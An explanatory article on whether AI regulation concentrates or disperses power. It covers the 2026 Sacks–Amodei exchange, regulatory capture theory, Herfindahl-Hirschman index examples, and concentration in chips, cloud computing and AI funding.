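# Concentration of power arguments for and against AI regulation

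## What does each side mean by concentration of power?

Supporters and opponents of artificial intelligence (AI) regulation both warn about concentrated power. Opponents warn that rules shield the largest AI companies from smaller rivals, or hand control of the technology to the state. Supporters warn that without rules, a few private firms decide matters that affect everyone. The two sides argued publicly in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker and David Sacks, formerly President Trump's White House AI adviser, took issue with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

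### The exchange of August 2026

It began on *All-In*, a technology podcast that Sacks co-hosts, when Baker said several people he trusted had told him Amodei had remarked that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point." Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas called the claim "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*. Baker thanked him for setting the record straight, but said the larger issue was how many serious people in Silicon Valley believed it. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* that Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks noted that Amodei never directly addressed it. The claim is hearsay, and the rest of the argument does not depend on it.

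Baker's broader point was that letting a small group of companies and governments hold the most powerful AI could be more dangerous than distributing it widely. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski had already made this point, comparing AI to railroads, oil and electricity, technologies that changed who could take part in the economy and who gained power from it. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) complained that AI safety debates focus on keeping powerful systems from bad actors and neglect who gets to build and decide. Baker cited Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who argued in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* that safety comes from a balance of power. Zuckerberg wrote that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, justice would improve. The essay also promotes Meta's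 own products and ends up equating Meta's lead in AI with a good outcome for individuals.

Amodei answered on X on 15 August. He called the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely "a false choice" and gave two distinct reasons.

His first reason is that institutions with fair procedures can spread power, because they vest it in ideas rather than people. He compared them to the courts, which can feel stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable individuals better than mob justice does. Whether regulation concentrates power therefore depends on what it contains. He wrote that Anthropic tries to back proposals that slow down frontier developers (companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached) while sparing smaller challengers, for instance by exempting companies below a certain revenue.

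The other reason is technological. Amodei wrote that AI tends to concentrate power "structurally" because of scaling laws, the observed pattern that models perform better when developers train them with more resources. The main resource is compute, the computing power used to train or run a model, and few can afford the largest amounts of it. That pressure would exist with or without regulation. Amodei also did not think it could be sufficiently countered by open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. He granted that these models help somewhat, but argued that they shift the advantage to whoever has the most chips, a point his opponents dispute.

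Sacks replied on 17 August with nine points, which 高 (2026) reported in *分散还是集中？* for the Chinese business daily Yicai. He accused Amodei of attacking a straw man, writing that critics do not oppose all regulation but do oppose an industry using rules to shield itself from competition. He pointed to Anthropic's hiring of senior AI officials from the Biden administration, its large government affairs department and a network of like-minded organisations that promote its preferred rules in the states and in Washington. He wrote that an agency that tested models before release would be a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for long queues, and that Chinese developers would not face the same delays. In his summary, Amodei thinks frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies think it is "too powerful to centralize".

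Lobbying of the kind Sacks described is good evidence that Anthropic wants to shape the rules. It is weaker evidence that the rules favour Anthropic, since that depends on their terms, and an exemption for small companies supports Amodei's side. The slogan also overstates Amodei's position. He supports testing frontier models before release, and said that the right rules would leave room for open-weight models.

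Kahn, who edits AI coverage at *Fortune*, sided with Amodei and compared AI regulation to restaurant regulation. San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety and labour rules, and although chains probably comply more easily than family businesses, Kahn thought the public was better off with the rules. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a restaurant is cheap to open and a frontier model is extremely expensive to train, so the same rule could apply to a market that already has very few firms.

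The two sides disagree partly because they use "concentration of power" to mean different things. Baker worries about who may use the strongest models and who decides that. Sacks mostly talks about who writes the rules, and Amodei's structural claim is about who can afford to build. Zuckerberg combined several of these concerns when he warned of superintelligence in the hands of a few "individuals, businesses, governments, or AI itself". The phrase covers market concentration, the political influence of private companies, and the power of the state, if we set aside AI itself, which raises the separate problem of human control over machines. A policy can reduce one of these kinds of concentration while increasing another.

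### Market concentration

Market concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales or use. It is the easiest of the three to measure. The standard yardstick is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all firms. Take a market of four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

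The Minneapolis Fed's *A widget example of the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2000) uses a market of ten firms with 10 percent each, which has an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. A monopoly has the maximum index of 100², or 10,000. Squaring the shares gives large firms disproportionate weight. In the four-firm market, the leader has 40 percent of sales but contributes more than half of the index.

American antitrust agencies use the index to judge mergers. The Department of Justice first adopted thresholds in 1982, when it called a market above 1,800 "highly concentrated" and a rise of 100 points significant. The 2023 merger guidelines returned to the 1,800 threshold, and the second Trump administration has kept those guidelines, as Global Legal Post reported. By that standard, the four-firm market is already highly concentrated. If its two smallest firms merged, their contribution would rise from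 500 (400 + 100) to 900 (30²), and the index would rise by 400 points to 3,400.

The index is simple to calculate, but ProMarket (2024) cautions that it needs the right data, starting with a decision about which market to measure. This matters for AI because people can run open-weight models without paying the developer. Suppose that the four firms above account for all paid sales, but that half of all use runs on free open-weight models. Measured by use, the four firms' shares fall to 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent, and contribute 750 points. If one developer made all the free models, its half of the market adds 2,500 points and the index comes to 3,250, higher than when only paid sales are counted. If ten developers split that half equally, they add only 250 points and the index comes to 1,000. The same industry can therefore look highly concentrated or much less so, depending on whether one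 counts money or use and on how many developers make the free models.

An incumbent is a firm already established in a market. When opponents of regulation say that rules "entrench incumbents", they predict that the index will stay high or rise, because compliance costs (what a firm spends on staff, audits, paperwork and delay to meet legal requirements) burden newcomers more.

### The political influence of private companies

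ProMarket separates the economic harms of concentration, such as higher prices and lower output, from threats to democracy and to the control of information. The threats are harder to measure, and they are what many supporters of regulation mainly have in mind.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with the power gathering in a few AI companies, which had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". In an essay the month before, he had warned of personal fortunes in the trillions of dollars and the outsize political influence they would bring. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Altman, the chief executive of rival OpenAI, voiced a similar fear about control in too few hands a week after the exchange on X. Both men run the companies in question, so their remarks can be read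 as candour or as positioning, and are poor evidence either way.

Companies also hold power over the people who depend on their products. When Anthropic introduced a mandatory 30-day data retention policy for its model Claude Fable 5, software developers began to doubt whether they could safely build on any single company's model, according to *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. No legislature voted on that policy, and a customer who disliked it could only switch to another company, which is easier in a market with an index of 1,000 than in one with 3,000.

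Opponents of regulation worry about corporate influence in the form of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry rather than the public. The idea owes most to the economist George Stigler, whom Sacks invoked in his reply to Amodei. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", in a dispute that Fortune (2025) covered. Some people who want AI regulated also fear capture. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

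An industry can capture its regulator even when its market is not concentrated. The newsletter mtslive, commenting on the August exchange, cited New York's taxi system, where the industry captured its regulator so thoroughly that licences became "a kind of heritable peerage". Thousands of people held those licences, so an index of market shares would have shown a fragmented trade, even though the rules kept newcomers out to benefit existing holders. Conversely, a dominant firm can face a regulator it does not control.

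### State power

State power over AI is a government's ability to decide what companies may build, who may use it and on what terms. The clearest recent example came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used its existing authority over technologies that may threaten national security to restrict exports of two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. It required a licence for use by any foreign national, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 for all users worldwide, including Americans. The restriction was temporary, but while it lasted one department determined access to a leading commercial product.

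A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders shows how differently one law can affect the three kinds of power. It would give the federal government 50 percent ownership of AI companies. Sacks opposes it, though Trump has hinted that he likes the idea of public stakes, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. The law would reduce private owners' control and increase the state's, giving the government both a say in the companies and a direct interest in their profits. The transfer itself would not change market concentration. Four companies with market shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would have the same shares the day after, and the index would still be 3,000. The index might then understate the problem, because companies with the same half-owner have less reason to undercut one another. Someone who fears billionaires could accurately call the bill a remedy for concentrated power, while someone who fears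 governments could just as accurately call it the worst example of concentrated power.

### The policies in dispute

Seven policies recur in the debate. The mildest new regulation requires large developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents, as California's SB 53 does. That law applies to companies that train models with very large amounts of compute and has a separate category for the largest of them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Federal law could override such state laws, which is called preemption. Most large technology and hardware companies are lobbying for a light, uniform national framework, 高 reported, while Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal standard is at least as strong as the state laws it replaces.

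Release approval goes further by making it illegal to release a model until a government or licensed body clears it. Amodei has compared it to aircraft certification. Limits on open-weight models could range from tests for the strongest ones to an outright ban, which Amodei says he does not support (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). Leading companies could also agree among themselves to slow down or to share safety measures. They might then need an antitrust exemption, which lets competitors coordinate in ways that competition law would otherwise forbid. Direct state control includes public ownership, as in the Sanders bill, and orders like the one that took Fable 5 offline.

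The remaining option is to make no new rules. Sacks came close to this position in September 2026, when he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the alarm about AI was "becoming a panic". Without new rules, as mtslive observed, companies make the decisions a regulator would have made, each guessing how the public and the government would react if its own precautions failed.

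## Why might regulation entrench the largest AI companies?

When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, he was using an argument that economists had been refining for half a century. Lancieri and Zingales (2022), in the essay collection *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, trace it to a study of electricity regulation by Stigler, of the University of Chicago, and Claire Friedland. They found no evidence that regulation lowered prices for consumers, which raised the question of why governments keep regulation if it fails at its stated job. *The theory of economic regulation*, which Stigler published in 1971, answered that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but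 later writers attached it to him.

### How a small group beats a large one

Stigler treated regulation as something that politicians sell and industries buy. Unlike a company, the state can coerce people by taxing them, banning their products or stopping them from entering a trade. An industry that wants to use this power gives politicians votes and resources, such as campaign money, in return.

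Customers usually lose the bidding over regulation because each of them has little at stake. Suppose a rule raises prices so that 100 million customers each lose $3 a year, and three companies share the $300 million. Hardly anyone will study a bill to save $3, but each company could sensibly spend millions of dollars to gain $100 million. Elections don't help much, because voters choose a representative only every few years and on many issues at once. Stigler imagined a representative who refuses favours to ten large industries. Each industry will work to elect someone more willing to grant them, while the customers who benefited from the refusals will barely notice.

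Having few companies also helps an industry lobby. A company gains from a favourable law even if it paid nothing towards the lobbying, so in a crowded industry each company waits for others to pay. Stigler conjectured that a more concentrated industry could spend more on getting the laws it wants. Frontier AI fits this description well because it has only a handful of leading developers.

An industry may prefer rules to cash subsidies because new firms could claim a share of the cash. Stigler's example was the American system of oil import quotas, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. Refiners would have been equally happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but they would have had to share it with anyone who opened a new refinery. Quotas kept the benefit with existing firms. The closest equivalent in AI would be a licence to train or release powerful models.

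Stigler's evidence was mixed. He compared the weight limits that 48 states placed on trucks in the early 1930s, when railroads wanted to restrict trucking. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where rail journeys were long enough that trucks competed less, and where roads were better. These three factors together explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. He conceded that his results on which occupations obtained licensing laws early were not robust.

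The oil quotas also complicate the argument about AI, because the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, while the largest received 3.8 percent. Stigler expected this, because politicians consider the number of firms and voters as well as sales, which gives small firms more influence under regulation than in an open market. His theory is about an industry gaining at the public's expense, so the narrower claim that regulation helps the largest AI companies against smaller ones needs a separate argument.

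### Politicians also need voters

Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague at Chicago, doubted that one group would take everything. In Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, a politician tries to maximise a majority M:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who benefit from a rule. The probability that a beneficiary supports the politician is f, and the probability that someone who pays for the rule opposes the politician is h. A bigger favour to the industry raises both f and h, so the politician gives the industry less than it would like.

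An invented example makes this concrete. A product costs $10 to make, and customers buy 30 − p units at a price of p dollars. The industry's profit is (p − 10)(30 − p). That is zero at $10, the competitive price, and reaches its maximum of $100 at $20, the monopoly price. Now suppose that a politician gains one unit of support for each dollar of profit and loses eight units for each dollar that customers pay above cost:

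(p − 10)(30 − p) − 8(p − 10) = (p − 10)(22 − p)

Support peaks at a price of $16, where the industry earns $84. This politician has raised the price from $10 if the market was competitive before, or cut it from $20 if it was a monopoly. Peltzman concluded more generally that whether new regulation raises or lowers prices depends on whether the market was previously competitive or monopolistic.

If Peltzman is right, regulation will probably raise AI prices where the market would otherwise be competitive, and lower them where a few companies would dominate anyway. He also thought that regulation shifts from protecting producers towards protecting consumers when an industry grows quickly and its technology improves, as is happening in AI. But his result is about prices and doesn't rule out entrenchment, because a government could cap what an AI company charges and still keep newcomers out.

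### Gaining from a rule that costs you money

The narrower argument about large and small firms comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). A company can profit from an expense if its competitors face a larger one, even if they stay in business. Rivals with higher costs produce less, so the company can raise its price or take some of their customers.

Salop and Scheffman compared raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, where a firm sells at a loss until its rivals give up. Predatory pricing is expensive and may never pay off, while raising rivals' costs can pay immediately. Their example of a cheap way to do this was a mandatory product standard, which might exclude competitors while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

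They considered a market with one dominant firm and many small ones. The dominant firm gains if the rule raises the price it can charge, at its existing level of sales, by more than it raises its own average cost. Rearranging their condition gives the size of that price rise:

price rise = rise in rivals' cost × (1 − σ)s ÷ [(1 − σ)s + d]

The dominant firm's market share is σ. The elasticities s and d measure how strongly the small firms' output and customers' demand respond to price. For a dominant firm with 60 percent of the market, if s is 2 and d is 0.8, the fraction is 0.8 ÷ 1.6, or one half. A rule that adds $10 to the cost of each unit that rivals produce then lets the dominant firm charge $5 more. The dominant firm gains if its own cost per unit rises by less than $5.

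The gain shrinks when customers can switch to other products. If d is 7.2, the price rises by only $1. An open-weight or foreign AI model that the rule does not cover could have this effect.

The cost of many duties proposed for AI companies doesn't rise with each sale, however. A safety audit costs roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, extended the theory to such fixed costs. A $2 million audit would take 10 percent of revenue at a company that earns $20 million a year, and 0.02 percent at one that earns $10 billion. That burden might lead small companies to leave the market or never enter it.

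If a law exempts every firm except the dominant one, it raises that firm's costs but not its rivals'. The exemption that Amodei favours is therefore hard to explain as a plan to raise small companies' costs. But an exemption can shrink over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a threshold set at today's frontier will catch many more models as the technology advances, including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. He prefers to regulate companies rather than individual models.

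Even a good rule made with good intentions can have this effect. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman argued that drug approval rules and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 can make medicines or banks safer overall and still burden small firms more than large ones. Salop and Scheffman similarly allowed that customers can be better off at a higher price if the change behind it makes the product more valuable to them. A safety standard might benefit hospitals in this way if it gave them good reason to trust AI.

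### How companies influence their regulators

Stigler and Peltzman said more about why companies would want to influence regulators than about how they do it. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the research on both, with an emphasis on utilities. One model in the review has three levels, typically a legislature, an agency and a firm. The legislature wants low electricity prices but cannot see the firm's true costs, so it relies on the agency to find out. If the agency reports that costs are low, the legislature cuts prices and the firm earns less, so the firm has a reason to reward the agency for keeping quiet. For an AI regulator, the hidden fact might be how dangerous a model is, or how cheaply a developer could make it safer.

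Regulators often have to ask AI companies for information they cannot get on their own. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that regulators may not have enough technical staff, and that even good technical staff won't know how a company tunes its models or weighs tradeoffs in practice. Dominant companies can then present their own internal procedures as "best practices", which competitors that work differently will struggle to comply with. The staffing problem may be less severe than Dickinson suggests, since Ball grants that the British and American AI safety institutes have recruited capable experts.

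Lobbyists can influence officials through information or pressure. They may say nothing false but leave out inconvenient facts, or they may threaten to fund a politician's opponent or run a public campaign. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who from 2009 to 2012 headed the White House office that reviews federal regulations, wrote in Lancieri and Zingales's collection that industries do make such threats, but most often to stop regulation.

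Staff also move between agencies and companies, a pattern known as the revolving door. An official who hopes for a job at a company may treat it leniently. This is harder to police than bribery because nobody has to propose a deal; the official can see whom the company has hired before. The prospect of a job can also make officials more rigorous, since a company may want to hire the official who understands the rules best. Critics have relied more on anecdote than on data, according to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door*, though researchers have begun to measure the effects. Sacks criticised Anthropic for hiring former officials, but those hires do not show that the officials favoured the company while in government.

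The last route is sincere persuasion, which Sunstein calls "epistemic capture." Nobody threatens the regulators or promises them anything, but they come to believe only part of the truth because of whom they listen to. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that capture need not involve corruption and can work through control of the agenda. If officials learn about AI mainly from three large developers, they may honestly conclude that a safe company looks like those three. Independent testing would help more than ethics rules, which can't do much here because nobody has broken one.

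### Why critics think AI is especially exposed

An article from the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI. It credits Adam Thierer, one of the institute's analysts, with observing that established AI companies often write the regulation themselves. Lawmakers face a worried public and have little expertise, so they turn to the companies they want to regulate and end up with "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". Thomas Metcalf argued more generally in a 2025 article in the journal *AI & Society* that AI is prone to regulatory capture because innovation is rapid, companies know more than regulators, and resources are concentrated.

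Dickinson's main example is California's consumer privacy law of 2018. A wealthy property developer had threatened to put a strict privacy measure to a public vote, and legislators rushed to pass their own bill to prevent it, relying partly on language from lobbyists and industry insiders. According to Dickinson, the large technology companies tried to shape the bill rather than block it, and they could absorb the cost of complying more easily than small competitors could. After California created a privacy agency, the large companies commented on its draft rules and hired former officials.

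This is good evidence that companies influence technology laws, but weaker evidence that the law entrenched them, since softer privacy rules also help small companies that trade in data. Dickinson concludes that the real choice is between the status quo and "whatever Google might wish the law to be". That overstates the case, because the law gave users new rights, as Dickinson accepts, and it existed only because a campaigner had threatened something stricter.

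Ball argues against a central AI regulator for a different reason. He agrees that regulators tend to defer to the companies they oversee, often through ordinary contact rather than corruption. But he also writes that technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely" to lobby for barriers against competitors in recent decades. He worries more about lawyers, doctors, teachers, media companies and financial firms, whose income AI threatens and who have a great deal of political influence. A single agency with power over all advanced AI would give them one place to use that influence. They might ask, for instance, that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with their work.

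Rules like that would mainly protect other industries from AI, but they might also entrench the largest AI companies if only those companies could afford to comply. Ball adds that a government regulator is itself a monopoly, which people would question in most other services. He proposes that the government authorise several competing private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers could opt in, and in return they would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. The weakness is that companies could choose a lenient overseer, and Ball includes safeguards against this.

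### Does a company's support for a rule prove capture?

The theory best explains what companies will try to get. It doesn't follow that they succeed, or that every rule they support favours them. Sunstein calls Stigler's general claim false. One counterexample he gives is the 2014 requirement for rear-view cameras in new cars, which car companies strenuously opposed and the government expected to cost more than $600 million a year. Peltzman himself now writes that industries often resist new regulation, then try to shape it once it exists. Moss and Carpenter, who edited a book on preventing capture, find that the older, more extreme accounts no longer have compelling evidence behind them.

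Regulation can favor established companies even when they haven't captured the regulator. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in Lancieri and Zingales's collection that Stigler made a logical mistake when he said a law's intended effects should be deduced from its actual effects. A perfectly neutral regulator will have more information about older companies, so it will be less uncertain about their products and approve them faster. An AI agency that had already reviewed ten models from one developer would probably clear the eleventh faster than a newcomer's first. In that case, replacing the officials would not help the newcomer, but paying for its tests might.

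Capture can also weaken rules. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where an industry gets an agency to water down a rule meant to serve the public. A company that lobbies against AI regulation can therefore also be suspected of seeking capture.

An AI company that asks for regulation may want to burden its rivals, but it may also believe that the technology is dangerous, or prefer a mild rule now to a harsh one later, or one national rule to many local ones. Susan Dudley, a former head of the White House regulatory office, gives the example of the car makers that endorsed tighter fuel standards in 2009 and so fended off a variety of state rules, along with foreign competition. She also cites the economist Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both supported bans on Sunday liquor sales, the Baptists on moral grounds and the bootleggers because the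 bans were good for business. Sincere safety advocates and a self-interested company could likewise support the same AI bill, and its effects would not depend on their motives.

Since all three motives lead to the same public statement, the statement says little about which one is at work. Some other behaviour would tell them apart:

| What happens | Wants to burden rivals | Sincerely concerned | Wants to avoid a stricter rule |
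|---|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers propose exempting close competitors | Opposes the exemption | Accepts it if the competitors' models pose little danger | Has little reason to object |
| The threat of a stricter rule disappears | Keeps supporting the bill | Keeps supporting the bill | Loses interest |
| An amendment makes the bill safer but costs the company more than its rivals | Opposes it | Accepts it | Opposes it |

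Support for small-company exemptions is a useful test of a leading AI developer's motives only if the exemptions cover companies just behind it. A leading developer loses nothing by exempting a start-up that was never going to compete with it, so Anthropic's support for such exemptions is not conclusive. The amendments companies request in private would be better evidence than their speeches, because the details of a law determine who bears the compliance costs.

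Whether a company already does what a bill requires doesn't show if it supports the bill out of concern about safety or to gain an advantage over rivals. A company that took the danger seriously would have adopted the precautions early. The bill would then cost it little and its rivals a lot, which is also what a company trying to raise rivals' costs would want.

For anyone worried about market concentration, a law's effects matter more than a company's motive for supporting or opposing it. The useful evidence is whether fewer companies enter the market and whether the leaders' shares grow, compared with a similar market without the law. Motive and effect can easily differ. Carpenter notes that the established drug companies fought the American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 "tooth and nail", although they stood to benefit most from them.

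## Would AI concentrate in a few companies without regulation?

Judging whether a law entrenches the largest AI companies requires some idea of how concentrated the industry would be without it. Amodei said in August 2026 that AI concentrates power "structurally", whatever legislators do. If he is right, exempting small companies from a rule will do little to help them catch up, and having no rules won't keep the market open. His opponents expect competition to keep it open, and they have some good evidence.

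### Why large developers have an advantage

A developer pays to train a model once and can then sell it to everyone. The economist Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, describes this as a high fixed cost of development with a low cost of replication. The average cost per customer is

average cost = F ÷ q + c

where F is the cost of training, q is the number of customers and c is the cost of serving each one. Konwinski puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Suppose that F is $3 billion and c is $5. A developer with 300 million customers then has an average cost of $15, while a developer with 10 million customers has an average cost of $305. The smaller company can't match the larger one's price without losing money, and no regulation caused the difference.

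How many developers can survive also depends on the size of the market. If customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, ten developers could each spend $3 billion a year on training. If the cost of staying at the frontier rises to $10 billion a year, only three could keep up. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that a bigger market often doesn't make room for more companies. Where companies can improve quality by spending more up front, they respond to a bigger market by doing so. AI fits this pattern well, because scaling laws mean a developer can improve its models by spending more on compute.

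Another advantage may come from customers. Zeytoon-Nejad notes that AI systems can improve with use and feedback, so a company that attracts users early might build a better product and then attract more users. This argument is weaker than the one about training costs, because the Chinese developer DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a strong model in January 2025, before it had many users.

The newest argument for expecting concentration is that an early lead could become very hard to overcome if the best model is the main tool for building the next one. *A Fable about the future of power*, in the newsletter Transformer, reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's researchers were using the company's models to automate much of their own work.

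Whether AI would concentrate in a few companies without regulation depends on what the followers lack. Suppose two developers improve in exactly the same way, but one is three months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always about 19 percent ahead (2^¼ ≈ 1.19). If AI researchers speed this up to a doubling every three months, the leader is twice as capable, although the follower is still only three months behind. Faster progress therefore widens the gap in capability, but the gap in months widens only if the leader has something the follower lacks, such as more compute or a research tool that the leader doesn't sell.

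### Chips and cloud computing

Accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models, are the most concentrated part of the industry. Advisor Perspectives' *Nvidia's Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the market at roughly 90 percent, while International Business Times Australia (2026) put it at 80 to 85 percent in April. An 80 percent share alone adds 6,400 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), and a market counts as highly concentrated above 1,800. Nvidia's rivals are growing, though. AMD, the second-largest maker of graphics processors, more than doubled its quarterly data-centre revenue to $6.7 billion, and Broadcom and Marvell make custom chips for large customers.

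The 90 percent figure also leaves out the chips Google designs for itself. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?* estimates that Google holds about a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, and that around three quarters of Google's share comes from its own chips. Those chips make up about 19 percent of the total, so Nvidia's share can't be much above 80 percent. Designing its own chips lets Google rely less on Nvidia, but few other companies could afford to do the same.

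Cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet, is less concentrated. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reported these estimates from Synergy Research Group for worldwide spending, with the contribution to the index added:

| Company | Share, Q3 2025 | Share, Q3 2026 | Index points, 2025 | Index points, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% | 841 | 676 |
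| Microsoft | 20% | 19% | 400 | 361 |
| Google | 13% | 16% | 169 | 256 |
| All three | 62% | 61% | 1,410 | 1,293 |

No other company held more than 4 percent in 2026, so the full index was below 1,400, under the 1,800 threshold. It also fell over the year, because Google gained at the expense of a larger company. Anthropic and SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, entered the top ten for the first time. This is some of the best evidence against the claim that every part of the industry is closing to competition.

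Ownership of AI chips, by contrast, appears to have become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Its newsletter put the share lower, at about two thirds, but also found a slight rise. The newsletter also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic depended almost entirely on these companies for compute.

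Even Google, the largest owner of AI chips, doesn't have enough of them. According to Transformer, it agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and supporting equipment, which comes to about $8,400 a month per GPU. The deal shows that chips are scarce and that companies will rent them to a direct competitor if the price is high enough.

### Ties between cloud companies and model developers

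Cloud companies often invest in the developers that rent their computers. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that this leaves the cloud companies best placed to win, since developers need more compute as their models grow. The cloud companies earn rent whichever model becomes popular. West (2026) told the US Senate Banking Committee in June that Big Tech used its revenues to pay for much of AI's infrastructure for years to protect its position in the cloud market.

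In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies gained rights to a share of the developers' revenue, and the developers had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for the developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about them.

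Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed the same three partnerships under its merger rules and did not open an in-depth investigation into any of them. It dropped the last case, on Microsoft and OpenAI, in March 2025, after deciding that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI.

AI developers' ties to large technology companies later loosened in some ways and tightened in others. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's compute contracts in October 2025, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed letters of intent to lease data centres directly, which Transformer described as the company's first such leases. But that month the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone raised $35 billion to finance Anthropic's lease of chips from Google's parent company, Alphabet. A developer can change who it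 leases data centres from and still depend on the few companies that own most of the chips.

Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, connect concentration in AI to older policy choices. AI companies train models on cloud infrastructure with data from the web, social media and data brokers, and reach customers through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that the United States never regulated the problems in these markets, which led to "new scales of market concentration", and that AI companies now build on these concentrated markets. They use "regulatory debt" to mean the problems that accumulate from relying on laws written for other industries. In their view, rules for a few frontier developers may be necessary but will leave the underlying markets as they are.

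They are right that leaving these markets alone did not keep them competitive, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects an unregulated AI market to disperse power. But regulation might not have kept them competitive either, since the same economies of scale would still have favoured large companies. The cloud data also weakens their argument, because cloud is the only one of these markets with good recent data here, and its concentration index is falling.

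### Funding, models and applications

Investors have put large sums into a few model developers. In the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, Anthropic $30.6 billion and xAI $20 billion, according to the accounting firm KPMG (2026). Their combined $172.6 billion was about 84 percent of the $206 billion raised in the ten largest venture rounds that quarter, and 52 percent of all venture investment worldwide.

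Venture funding remained concentrated. In the second quarter, Anthropic alone raised $65 billion, more than 60 percent of the money in the ten largest deals, while the number of venture deals fell to its lowest since 2017 (KPMG, 2026). In the third quarter, total venture investment dropped to $170.9 billion, but investors still put billions into a small number of AI rounds (Financial News, *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter*, 2026).

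Funding isn't market share, however, and some of this money went to challengers. xAI, founded in 2023, caught up by raising a large round. It then became part of SpaceX, so it can also be cited as an example of consolidation. Corporate investors took part in deals worth $149.1 billion in the second quarter, about two thirds of the total, which suggests that raising money from established companies is often a new developer's best way to reach the frontier.

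Market shares for the models themselves are harder to measure, partly because the leading developers have counted revenue differently. When a cloud company sells Anthropic's models, Anthropic books the full amount as revenue and pays for the compute along with a share of the proceeds. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20 percent in similar cases, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If customers had spent $100 on each developer's models through a cloud company, Anthropic would have booked $100 and OpenAI $20, so a revenue table could have put Anthropic's share of these sales at 83 percent instead of 50.

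Counting companies is rougher but avoids this problem. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five of the top frontier developers. If five companies split a market equally, each adds 20², or 400, to the index, for a total of 2,000, which is still highly concentrated by the American standard. A sixth equal competitor would lower the index to 1,667.

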